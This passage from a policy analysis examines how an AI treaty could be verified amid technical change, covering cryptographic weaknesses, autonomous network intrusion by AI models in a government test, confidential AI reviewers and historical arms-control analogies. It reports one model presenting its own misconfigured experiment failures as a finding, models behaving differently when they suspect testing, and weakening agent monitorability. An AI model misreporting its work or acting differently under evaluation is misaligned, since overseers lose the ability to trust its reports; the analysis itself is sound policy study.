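On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed weaknesses in cryptography that already protects the internet. Their researchers had found these separately while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, have always existed and are not an immediate threat to the public. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. The weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to such cryptography by mid-2027 instead of several years from now.

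The companies told the American government about the weaknesses first and have restricted access to the details, which would cause trouble under a treaty. A Chinese official with a verification device that used older cryptography could not know whether American agencies were able to forge its reports or read its records, and might reasonably insist on replacing it. Records that an adversary copied years ago would remain at risk even after the replacement, because new cryptography can't protect existing copies. Carrying the most sensitive files to a trusted data centre by hand would reduce this danger.

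There is also some doubt about two of the newer standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which rely on mathematical structures called lattices. In November, Anthropic found a theoretical attack on lattice problems that would need a large quantum computer. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that the attack currently needs vastly more computing resources than earlier ones, which are themselves far beyond practical reach. The group expects the attack to improve but can't say whether it will ever threaten the standards. It recommends continuing the switch to them, since a quantum computer would break the older systems much more easily. Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it is "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics of the two standards over the long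 run.

Even sound cryptography doesn't help if an attacker takes over the computer that uses it. The British AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on the institute's hardest simulated company network, which had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every run they completed, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

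The test doesn't show that AI models could break into a well-defended treaty network, because the models' safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the models a head start. But attackers can afford many attempts at $50 each, and a verification device might stay in place for ten years or more while the models improve. Connecting the device to a wider network for convenience now looks like a bad idea.

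### Proofs about software

AI also makes it easier to build software without certain flaws. Formal verification produces a mathematical proof that a program has a stated property for every input the proof covers, whereas ordinary testing tries only some inputs. A small program called a proof checker confirms each step of the proof.

Formally verifying software used to take years of expert work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries (*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*). Anthropic's Claude wrote the proofs, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. Some show that single-threaded test programs built from a library for one type of chip cannot crash with a memory error on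 any input up to a set size. Attackers commonly use memory errors to take over computers.

Proofs of this kind could help two states that distrust each other, because each can run the proof checker on its own computers without having to trust the other's programmers or the AI that wrote the proof. A device's firmware could come with two proofs. One would assure the inspected state that the device never outputs more than a hash and a yes or no, so it cannot leak the model. The other would assure the inspectors that the device always reports a failed check.

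These properties are harder to prove than the absence of memory errors, and someone has to state them correctly first. A proof covers only the program. It can't reveal a hidden change in the chip or show that the device is running the verified version. It also can't repair a weak algorithm, so a flawless implementation of HAWK would have been just as vulnerable.

### Equipment that can survive a broken part

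Negotiators should expect some of the cryptography in their equipment to fail while the treaty is in force, and make the cryptography replaceable. Otto reports that America's National Security Agency now treats replaceability as being as important as strength, and has told operators of sensitive systems to identify equipment that they cannot update. The Cryptography Incident Review Group also recommends combining schemes based on different mathematics. A device could sign each report with two such schemes, and inspectors would accept the report only if both signatures were valid, so a forger would have to break both schemes.

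Replaceable cryptography creates a new risk, because anyone who can update a device can also sabotage it. The device could accept only updates signed by both governments. If the signatures could not be trusted, inspectors from both sides could meet at the site and swap a small module by hand.

Simple devices are easier to protect. A sealed power meter that only records and signs its readings needs much less code than a server, so a complete proof about its software is more realistic. It could also use an old type of chip with circuits large enough for both sides to examine, and send its data through a link that physically cannot carry anything back.

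Seals and cameras protect against the kind of attack that defeated the enclaves, which required physical access to the machine. A mathematical discovery would not let anyone open a metal seal remotely. However, inspectors have to visit often enough to notice a broken seal, and engineers still need to develop suitable tamper-proof enclosures for servers, according to Baker and colleagues.

The last defence is to combine layers of verification that don't fail for the same reason. If three layers each miss a violation 20 per cent of the time and fail independently, all three miss it only 0.8 per cent of the time. But if all three sign their reports with the same scheme, and there is a 5 per cent chance that the violator can forge its signatures, the chance that all three miss the violation rises to nearly 6 per cent. Most of that comes from the shared scheme, so adding a fourth layer that uses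 the same scheme would hardly help.

Three of the six layers that Baker and colleagues propose are devices that produce digital data, so they could easily share such a weakness. The other three rely on people and would be less exposed to it. If a newly discovered flaw forced both governments to distrust their devices, inspectors could count chips and guard idle machines until engineers replaced the devices.

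## Does more capable AI help inspectors or violators more?

More capable AI helps inspectors with large amounts of well-defined work, such as sorting satellite images and reading logs. It helps violators by letting a small team do research that used to take a large one, which leaves fewer people who could report it. As of late 2026, AI models are better at doing research than at judging whether someone else's research breaks a rule. AI therefore stands to improve checks on buildings and chips the most, and it is likely to weaken checks that rely on informants.

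### Searching for hidden sites

AI can't find a site that gives off no distinctive sign, such as one with only 100 H100-equivalents.

For larger sites, AI can make a thorough search practical by shrinking the list of suspect buildings. Suppose, using invented figures, that a country has 500,000 large buildings, 20 of them hidden data centres. Image software recognises 90 per cent of the data centres and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other buildings. Electricity records show a steady load at 90 per cent of the hidden sites still on the list and at 5 per cent of the rest. Customs and financial records then reveal a suspicious purchase for 60 per cent of the remaining hidden sites and 2 per cent of the others.

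| Evidence used so far | Hidden sites on the list | Other buildings on the list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 500,000 |
| Satellite images | 18 | 5,000 |
| Images and electricity records | 16 | 250 |
| Images, electricity, customs and financial records | 10 | 5 |

Inspectors could visit the remaining 15 buildings in a few weeks. But the search has also discarded half of the hidden sites, so ranking buildings by all the evidence would be better than eliminating one for a single missing clue. The example also treats the clues as independent, but a state hiding a site will try to suppress all of them.

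The images alone leave about 5,000 buildings to examine. At four hours each, that would take one analyst ten years, and recent models could help. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested six models on its own work. Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would, but not as well as Epoch AI expects of its staff. However, finding an unknown site is harder than analysing a known one.

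Matching records by hand is slow because one shipment of chips may appear in a customs file under a trading company, in bank records under its parent company, and in a utility's files only as an address. AI models can read all these files, in several languages, and suggest which entries refer to the same shipment. Epoch AI's tests didn't measure this skill, so there is no good evidence yet of how often a model would miss a link or invent one. Inspectors should also expect AI to make consistent false paperwork easier to produce, so they should compare a state's records with ones it doesn't control, such as a foreign chipmaker's list of serial numbers.

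### A reviewer that reports only a verdict

A laboratory's code and logs would show inspectors a great deal about compliance, but also many of its secrets. An AI model could read them instead, inside a sealed system that releases only a verdict. Such a confidential AI reviewer would extend the enclave method of testing secret models to a laboratory's records:

1. The two governments agree on a question, such as whether the logs match the training run that the operator declared. They also agree on the possible answers, for example "consistent", "inconsistent" and "unclear".
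2. The operator commits to its records by giving the inspectors a hash of them.
3. The inspectors pick a random sample, and the operator loads those records into the sealed system.
4. The AI model reads them and chooses one of the answers.
5. A small separate program releases that answer, and the system erases everything else.

AI's main attraction for inspectors is speed. A billion tokens is roughly 750 million words, which would take a person about 25 working years to read at 250 words a minute. A model the size of Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 would need about 7 × 10^19 FLOP to read them once, which would take one H100 two days at 40 per cent of its top speed. Reasoning about the text would take longer, but the cost would still be small compared with the cost of the site under inspection.

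A verdict chosen from three possible answers carries at most 1.6 bits of information, while a trillion-parameter model stored at 16 bits per parameter takes up 16 trillion bits. Nobody could smuggle out the model through these verdicts, but a single answer could still reveal something valuable, such as whether a rival has adopted a particular training method. The operator would therefore need a say in which questions the inspectors may ask, and how many.

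Both sides would have to trust the machine. Someone with physical access can defeat today's secure enclaves, so the most sensitive reviews would have to run in a data centre that both sides guard.

Trust in the AI model is a harder problem. If an American company had trained it, Chinese officials might suspect that it would overlook American violations. They could not settle the matter by examining the model, because current techniques for understanding a model's inner workings are inadequate for proving anything about it to another party, according to the United Nations brief. Each government could bring its own reviewer, and an alarm from either one would lead to further checks.

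Letting both governments examine the reviewer also creates a risk that a violator with a copy could test disguises in private until one worked. But if the inspectors keep the model secret, the operator can't tell whether they have built it to make false accusations. A possible compromise is to treat the model as the inspectors' secret input and let both sides examine only the small program that controls what leaves the system. An "inconsistent" verdict would then lead to a visit by human inspectors and would not count as proof.

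### How good is AI's judgement?

Epoch AI's tests give some idea of how far inspectors could rely on such a reviewer. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded models in October against the standards for the organisation's own employees. The two best, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. In that test, models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. In November, the newer Claude Fable 5.2 reached 82 per cent, but no model met the full standard on any task.

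In the October test, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and allowed them too few tokens, so 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. An AI reviewer that made the same kind of mistake in an inspection might report a badly configured sensor as evidence of a violation. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people, which is also a weakness in a reviewer.

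Models do worse on tests of research judgement. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better AI safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for humans and 50 per cent for guessing. With only 92 pairs, luck could shift a score by about 10 points in either direction, so the model's result is barely distinguishable from guessing. Newer models did no better in a November rerun, where two scored near chance and one scored below it (Wang, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026).

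METR's November update on AI capabilities also included tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Much of an inspector's work is better defined than this. Checking whether logged operations add up to the declared total is a calculation that today's models would probably do well. Deciding whether a research project is a forbidden step towards superintelligence is much closer to what TASTE measures. An agreement could give AI reviewers the well-defined questions and leave judgments about research to people. Before relying on an AI reviewer, a treaty body could examine it with TASTE and two similar tests from October, *rTaste* (2026)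 and *TasteVal* (2026).

An AI's poor judgement is less of a handicap to someone using it for research, because a human expert can discard the bad ideas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's report on an exercise in which experts used its Mythos 5.2 model for difficult scientific work. Anthropic noted "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as exaggerating how new a minor variation was. But 27 of the 32 participants said that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed.

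### Secret research with fewer people

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October OpenAI's AI agents completed 46 per cent of the research tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The success rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. Researchers chose which tasks to hand over, so the figures don't mean that AI does 46 per cent of OpenAI's research.

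AI that can monitor training runs could help either side. Inspectors could use it to watch a declared run, or a secret project could use it to operate with fewer engineers on the night shift.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. The best public models reached 27 hours in November on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and METR reports that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. If the trend continued, models could complete tasks that take a person a month, about 170 hours, within ten months. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, so an agreement signed in 2027 would have to allow for that possibility from the start.

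AI's effect on secrecy depends on how many people it lets a project do without. According to Bot Mutiny, METR estimates a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic, but only 1.4-fold when it includes models from all developers. The table starts with a secret project that would need 1,000 researchers without AI, each with a one in a thousand chance of reporting it. It assumes that doubling the speed of work halves the staff needed.

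| Speed-up | Researchers needed | Chance that none of them reports the project |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 37% |
| 1.4 times | 710 | 49% |
| 1.9 times | 530 | 59% |
| 10 times | 100 | 90% |

The two middle rows probably exaggerate the effect, because AI accounts for only part of the measured speed-up and research also depends on compute. The last row is hypothetical, but it may understate the danger, because a government that needs only 100 researchers can pick the most loyal ones. If each had a one in 5,000 chance of talking, the project would have a 98 per cent chance of staying secret.

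A project that replaces researchers with AI needs more chips. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, $2,400 pays for 40 of them running all day. A hundred such researchers would need up to 4,000 H100s, depending on how much of the list price is profit. Those chips would draw about 5.6 megawatts, still below the level at which satellite images can reliably detect the site. If the project used a foreign company's online service instead, that company might notice the activity.

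AI replaces researchers more easily than it replaces the people who build and repair data centres. A project that needs tens of thousands of chips still needs these workers, so informants remain useful for detecting it.

Automation weakens research bans the most. The MIRI proposal depends on the relevant skills being rare, but a state that has a model with those skills can run as many copies as its chips allow. Inspectors enforcing a ban would also have to decide which projects are dangerous, and AI can't yet help them much with that.

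Automating research helps inspectors at declared laboratories in one way: AI agents normally record the commands they run and the results they get, whereas two researchers can discuss an idea over lunch and leave no trace. A confidential reviewer could read those records if the laboratory had to keep them. The agents' written reasoning would be weaker evidence. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

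### Method by method

| Method | How AI helps inspectors | How AI helps violators | Whom the evidence favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite analysis | Cheaper search of large areas | Little, because a big site still needs cooling | Inspectors, for large sites |
| Record matching | Links between files in many languages | Cheaper false paperwork | No direct evidence |
| Code and log review | Far more reading than people could do | Better-disguised code | Inspectors for simple totals; no direct evidence for disguised work |
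| Capability tests | More tests in less time | Models that recognise a test | Violators |
| Whistleblowing | Little so far | Fewer people who know | Violators, if automation continues |
| Research limits | Records of what AI agents did | Faster work by smaller teams | Violators |

Limits based on capability tests become less dependable when a model suspects it is being tested, because it may then behave differently. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports this suspicion in recent models.

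Automated attacks on networks and cryptography, which could compromise the inspectors' own equipment, also favour violators.

Part of the imbalance comes from how developers train models. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics because a program can check the answers, and that it is harder to use where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm. People running a secret project can quickly measure whether a new method produced a better model. Inspectors seldom learn whether they were right, because confirmed violations are rare and a well-hidden one may never be discovered.

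Governments could create that feedback through exercises in which one team plants mock violations in logs, purchase records or a real data centre, and another searches for them with AI. The organisers would know where the violations were, so they could measure how many each reviewer missed and how often it raised a false alarm. Developers could then train better reviewers on the results. The exercises would also fill the gaps in the table for record matching and disguised code. A reviewer trained this way might still miss violations disguised in ways the exercises had not included, so the organisers would have to keep inventing new disguises.

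Inspectors could fall behind under an agreement that stops AI from improving, because their tools would stop improving while a violator's might not. They could partly make up for this by running the permitted models for longer on each case. Negotiators could also allow a stronger model for inspection alone, but both governments would then have to guard a model that the agreement forbids to everyone else.

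## How did earlier treaties and export controls cope with changing technology?

Earlier treaties and export controls coped best with changing technology when governments could change a numerical limit without renegotiating the whole agreement, and when inspectors had the right to look beyond what states declared. Without these powers, governments often took years to fix a rule that technology had made outdated. This happened with controls on supercomputers, nuclear tests, uranium enrichment and chemicals that damage the ozone layer, though technology changed more slowly in those cases than it would with AI.

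### Export limits on supercomputers

In the 1990s the United States required a licence to export any computer above a certain speed, because fast computers help with nuclear weapon design and code-breaking. Officials measured speed in MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, describes how the limit rose. The limits shown in the table from 1996 onward applied to a group of countries that included China, Russia, India and Pakistan.

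| Date | Limit |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS |
| 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS |
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS (2,000 for military buyers) |
| July 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS (6,500 for military buyers) |
| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS for all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |
| February 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops (new unit) |
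| March 2023 | 70 weighted teraflops (previously 29) |

Between 1992 and 2002, the export-control limit on computer performance doubled about once a year because ordinary computers kept reaching it. A new desktop computer in 2004 was at least thirty times as fast as the machines that had counted as supercomputers in 1992. The 2002 limit reportedly matched the performance of a popular server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors.

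The rule also applied only to single machines, so buyers could exceed the limit by linking many unrestricted ones. *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, reported that engineers had used ordinary parts to build linked systems of about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit at the time.

Changing the unit took much longer than changing the number. A study for the American government had called MTOPS a poor benchmark in 1995, and three more reports recommended dropping it in 2000 and 2001. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls, agreed on a replacement in December 2005. The American rule followed in April 2006, with Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The new unit counts operations on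 numbers of 64 bits or more:

score = sum over all processors of (weight × trillions of operations per second)

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and 0.3 for all others. A limit of 0.75 therefore allowed 2.5 trillion operations a second on ordinary processors. The weighting made it easier to separate special-order supercomputers from commercial servers. But the unit has also become outdated because developers train AI mostly with 16-bit or shorter numbers, and the United States had to create a separate score for AI chips.

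Even increases that every member supported took a long time to become American law. One agreed in December 2002 took a year (the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003)), one agreed in December 2015 took nine months (the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016)), and the latest in the table took fifteen months. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) explains that American law requires a report to Congress 60 days before such a change, and that members chose a limit of 70 to leave room for a few years' growth.

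The auditors' more basic complaint was that officials set the limits by what was already on sale and never worked out which military uses they wanted to prevent. For example, GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) reports that officials had licensed 29 computers for export under extensive conditions since 2002, and that 28 of them no longer needed a licence under the new 2006 limit.

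An AI agreement would face the same pressure from civilian buyers, and a harder political task. The export limits on computers rose, which pleased manufacturers, but a compute threshold meant to hold back a particular capability has to fall as algorithms improve, and each cut brings more companies under the rules. Export officials could also stop checking old computers. By January 2002 they had a backlog of about 700 checks on exported computers, some of which were no longer fast enough to need checking. AI inspectors could not clear a backlog this way, because an old chip can still do as much training as when it was new.

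### Nuclear test bans

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests in 1958. Seismometers could detect underground explosions but could not always distinguish them from earthquakes, so the negotiators argued over how many suspicious events inspectors could visit each year. According to TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*, the Soviet Union proposed three inspections in August 1960, against an American suggestion of 20. By February 1963 the Americans had come down to seven, while the Soviets would accept two or three.

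Part of the gap came from a misunderstanding. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, Soviet officials came away from two informal conversations, held without an interpreter, believing that the American negotiator had offered two to four inspections. The negotiator insisted that the figure had been eight to ten. Scientists from both countries had suggested automatic seismic stations, but Kennedy's science adviser thought that too little was known about Soviet earthquakes to do without inspections. Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative* that no seismologist had produced either side's number. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept.

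In July 1963 Khrushchev refused inspections altogether, so the negotiators turned to a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which required no inspections. They finished it in ten days. Kimball and Boese (2003) write in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* that testing continued underground for three decades, partly because Kennedy had won the military's support by promising an aggressive underground programme. They add that the public pressed less for a full ban once the fallout was gone.

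In 1974 the two superpowers agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, which meant that each had to work out the size of the other's explosions from seismic waves. National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) gives the formula:

magnitude = A + 0.75 × log10(yield in kilotons)

The constant A depends on the rock. It is 4.45 for the Soviet site in eastern Kazakhstan but 4.05 for Nevada, where the ground carries the waves less well. A Soviet test at the treaty's limit of 150 kilotons would register a magnitude of about 6.1. An American analyst who used the Nevada constant would calculate about 510 kilotons and report a gross violation. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations of the limit in the 1980s. The Senate consented to the treaty only in September 1990, after negotiators had added extensive verification protocols,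 as van der Vink and Paine recount.

Detection kept improving in the meantime. By 2012 seismologists could detect explosions of about 200 tons anywhere in the world and about 20 tons in places they watched from nearby stations. The National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002) reports that archived recordings from Central Asia, which became available after the Soviet Union broke up, also revealed 26 nuclear explosions at the Kazakh site that Western seismologists had missed.

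States completed a comprehensive nuclear test ban in 1996, 33 years after the partial one. Much of the delay was political. Later analysis found that the monitoring network that experts proposed in 1958 would have done far more than the negotiators of 1963 thought necessary. The comprehensive ban has still not entered into force, but its monitoring network grew from three certified stations in October 2000 to 264 in February 2011.

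AI inspectors face a problem that seismologists did not. The training run needed to produce a given capability gets smaller every year, whereas a one-kiloton explosion shakes the ground as much today as it did in 1963. But a limit on AI training could have a side effect similar to that of the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which led weapons laboratories to move their tests underground. Kaplan expects a limit on pretraining loss to cause a shift to reinforcement learning.

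### Uranium enrichment

Natural uranium is 0.7 per cent uranium-235 by isotope. Most power reactors need uranium with 3 to 5 per cent, and weapons usually need about 90 per cent. Under the agreements that most states signed from the 1970s, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) measured the nuclear material that a state had declared, at the places the state had declared.

The first big enrichment plants pumped uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers. The wartime American plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, was about 800 metres long. Centrifuges, which spin the gas at high speed, do the same work with about a fiftieth of the electricity. Engineers measure the work in separative work units, and enriching enough uranium for one bomb takes around 5,000 of them:

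| Method | Electricity per unit | Average power for one bomb's worth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion | about 2,400 kWh | 1.4 megawatts |
| Centrifuges | about 50 kWh | 29 kilowatts |

A diffusion plant also has to be enormous to work, while a small centrifuge plant fits in an ordinary industrial building and needs little more power than the sixteen H100s that the MIRI proposal would allow outside monitored facilities.

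After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret uranium enrichment programme, partly at a site that the IAEA visited regularly to check declared material. Iraq had worked on centrifuges, but its main effort used giant electromagnets. Anyone looking only for the latest technology would have missed that effort, because the Americans had given up the method after the Second World War.

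The IAEA's members took six years to agree on a remedy. The Model Additional Protocol of 1997 requires states to declare much more, including centrifuge manufacturing and enrichment research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours for another building on a site they are already inspecting. They can also swab surfaces to look for tiny particles of uranium. But each state has to accept the protocol separately. More than 140 have done so. Iran, where an exiled opposition group exposed an undeclared plant at Natanz in 2002, has applied the protocol only for limited periods and has never ratified it.

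The shift from gaseous diffusion to centrifuges in uranium enrichment is the closest parallel to AI, because enrichment plants became smaller and remained just as dangerous. Centrifuges took decades to replace diffusion and cut the electricity needed about fiftyfold. The compute needed for a given AI capability is falling faster. If algorithmic progress is threefold a year, it would fall fiftyfold in about three and a half years.

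Software has no equivalent of the swabs that inspectors use to collect uranium particles, which can stay on a wall for years. If an operator deletes the files from a training run, inspectors may have nothing left to examine except any tamper-proof logs made at the time.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Each party reports its production and its consumption, which the treaty defines as:

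consumption = production + imports − exports

The Montreal Protocol weights each chemical by how much it damages the ozone layer. The original agreement would have halved the use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Within a few years, scientists had found that the damage was worse than expected, and industry had found substitutes sooner than expected.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol could respond quickly because the treaty lets them adjust the limits on chemicals it already covers. If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided it includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the others. Adjustments bind every party six months after official notification, without new ratification. In June 1990 the parties agreed to end CFC production almost entirely by 2000, and the change took effect in March 1991. In November 1992 they moved the date for developed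 countries forward to 1996, and that change took effect ten months later. Expert panels assess the science and the available substitutes at least every four years to inform these decisions.

Adding new chemicals to the Montreal Protocol requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The parties adopted the first amendment in June 1990, and it took more than two years to enter into force. An AI agreement could have the same weakness if its parties could quickly lower a threshold for pretraining but needed a new treaty to cover reinforcement learning.

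Ozone was an easier case than AI for two reasons. First, a company that gave up CFCs could buy a substitute that did no comparable damage, whereas a developer short of compute can use a better algorithm to produce the same capability that the treaty is meant to limit. Second, unlike secret training runs, CFCs can be detected by sampling the atmosphere, because they escape into the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China.

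The voting rule may not transfer to AI either, because the United States and China are unlikely to let other states outvote them on the size of their AI models. Any adjustment would probably need both countries' consent.

### Telling military from civilian technology

AI chips have far more civilian uses than enrichment plants do. Daley explains why this matters using two ideas he credits to the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe: how easily an outsider can distinguish a technology's military use from its civilian use, and how deeply the two are integrated. Missile silos are easy to recognise and separate from ordinary industry. But a fermenter may make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may contain many trade secrets. This is one reason the treaty banning biological weapons still has no standing inspection system.

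Daley places large AI data centres between these two. They are easy to spot, but the same chips may serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and military programmes. An inspector who checks compliance with a training limit could learn how fast a country can mobilise its computing power and where its bottlenecks are.

Daley describes a vicious circle in which a state that fears spying hands over less data, leaving more doubt about its compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. Better AI analysis speeds up the circle by adding to this fear, because it can extract more secrets from the same compliance data. Doubts about compliance also divided opponents and supporters of a full ban on nuclear tests, since a tester could muffle an explosion in a large underground cavity. Opponents assumed that this would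 be easy, supporters stressed how hard it was, and science alone could not settle how much risk was acceptable.

Daley proposes monitoring that reveals whether a state is complying and as little else as possible, in a form that the inspected state can check. He says it is conjecture whether this would work against a determined government. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is more hopeful and reports a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the British AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected shared code and ran it on private data from more than one organisation. But he too doubts that today's secure enclaves would withstand a great power, so Daley's caution seems right for state secrets.

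The history of test bans suggests a limit to Daley's argument. Better seismometers made agreement easier because they could detect tests from outside the country, which reduced the need for on-site inspections. The circle Daley describes is strongest where verification depends on access to sites, and AI verification will depend more on access as sites become too small to see from space.

### What carries over to AI

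Speed of revision matters even more for AI than it did in these cases. If the compute needed for a capability falls between threefold and sixfold a year, a fifteen-month delay, like the one before the latest American computer limit took effect, would leave a new threshold four to nine times too high from the start. Even a six-month delay, as under the ozone treaty, would leave it about twice too high. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) warn in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that AI laboratories can alter global security faster than states can design rules. Negotiators could allow for the delay by choosing each threshold to suit the date it takes effect, as the Wassenaar members did when they left room for growth.

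A numerical threshold is easier to revise well if the parties have agreed on what it is for. The American officials who raised the export limits on computers had no such standard, so they raised them as more powerful computers came onto the market. If an AI agreement named the capabilities it was meant to prevent, experts could judge a threshold by whether it helped prevent them.

An AI agreement should include rights to search for undeclared activity from the start. Iraq's secret nuclear programme made it obvious that the IAEA needed broader rights of this kind, but the agency has spent nearly thirty years persuading states to accept them one at a time. A secret AI project could finish long before states agreed to add such rights later.

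States can start testing verification methods before they agree a treaty. An international Group of Scientific Experts worked on seismic monitoring for two decades before the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty adopted many of its ideas. Daley thinks AI needs similar joint work, in short cycles that can be revised, perhaps starting with unofficial exercises. A useful early exercise would be to run known workloads on each country's chips and compare the measurements. Without this, inspectors could assume the wrong efficiency for a rival's data centre, just as an analyst could misjudge the size of a nuclear test in Kazakhstan by using a seismic constant measured in Nevada.

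## How can an agreement be written to survive technical change?

An agreement lasts longer if its compute limit starts well below the level its drafters consider dangerous and can be lowered without a new negotiation. But if methods keep improving, a dangerous capability will eventually need less compute than the smallest training run that inspectors can monitor. After that, the agreement has to rely on rules about chips, research and companies, some of which are very expensive or greatly restrict freedom.

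### How long a limit can last

Suppose a dangerous capability needs C FLOP today, the compute it needs falls g-fold a year, and the parties can change the limit only after L years. Just before the change takes effect, the capability will need C / g^L, so the limit should satisfy:

limit ≤ C / g^L

L includes the wait for the next review, the negotiation, and the time until the decision is binding. If the capability needs 10^26 FLOP and L is two years, the limit should be at most 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP if g is 3, and 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP if g is 6.

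Drafters would have to guess both C and g. If their estimate of C could be ten times too high, they should divide the limit by another ten. The treaty itself may also change g. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models algorithmic progress as a result of investment in compute, and the length of the tasks that AI can complete as growing in proportion to compute. In this model, a treaty that slowed the growth of compute would also slow algorithmic progress, so a margin based on past rates would be larger than necessary. But the model excludes by assumption the case where drafters would need the margin most, in which AI keeps improving its own software on fixed hardware.

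The limit also has a lower bound, because nobody can enforce a limit below the smallest run that inspectors can monitor. If that run uses F FLOP, the two bounds meet after:

t = log(C / F) / log g

The table shows this time in years for a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today.

| Smallest run inspectors can monitor | g = 1.5 | g = 3 | g = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 5.7 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 11.4 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
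| 10^23 FLOP | 17.0 | 6.3 | 3.9 |

Drafters run out of workable limits even earlier, because each new limit has to last until the next change. With a floor of 10^24 and a two-year delay, they can set the last safe limit after 2.2 years at g = 3 and after seven months at g = 6.

Setting a floor of 10^24 FLOP already assumes that inspectors are good at finding small clusters. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to find clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents, are unsure about 1,000, and think anything below 100 may be quite difficult. In 100 days, 1,000 H100s can perform about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP and 100 H100s can perform a tenth of that, so 10^24 falls in the range where they are unsure.

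### How MIRI arrived at its numbers

MIRI sets two compute thresholds, 10^24 FLOP for the ban on training and 10^22 FLOP for monitoring. In an essay on these thresholds, it says it would rather limit capabilities directly, but nobody knows what a model can do until it has been trained, and by then it may be too late. Nobody knows how much compute would produce superintelligence either. Researchers have measured how pretraining loss falls as compute grows, but loss is hard to translate into real abilities, and the measurements assume that algorithms and data stay the same.

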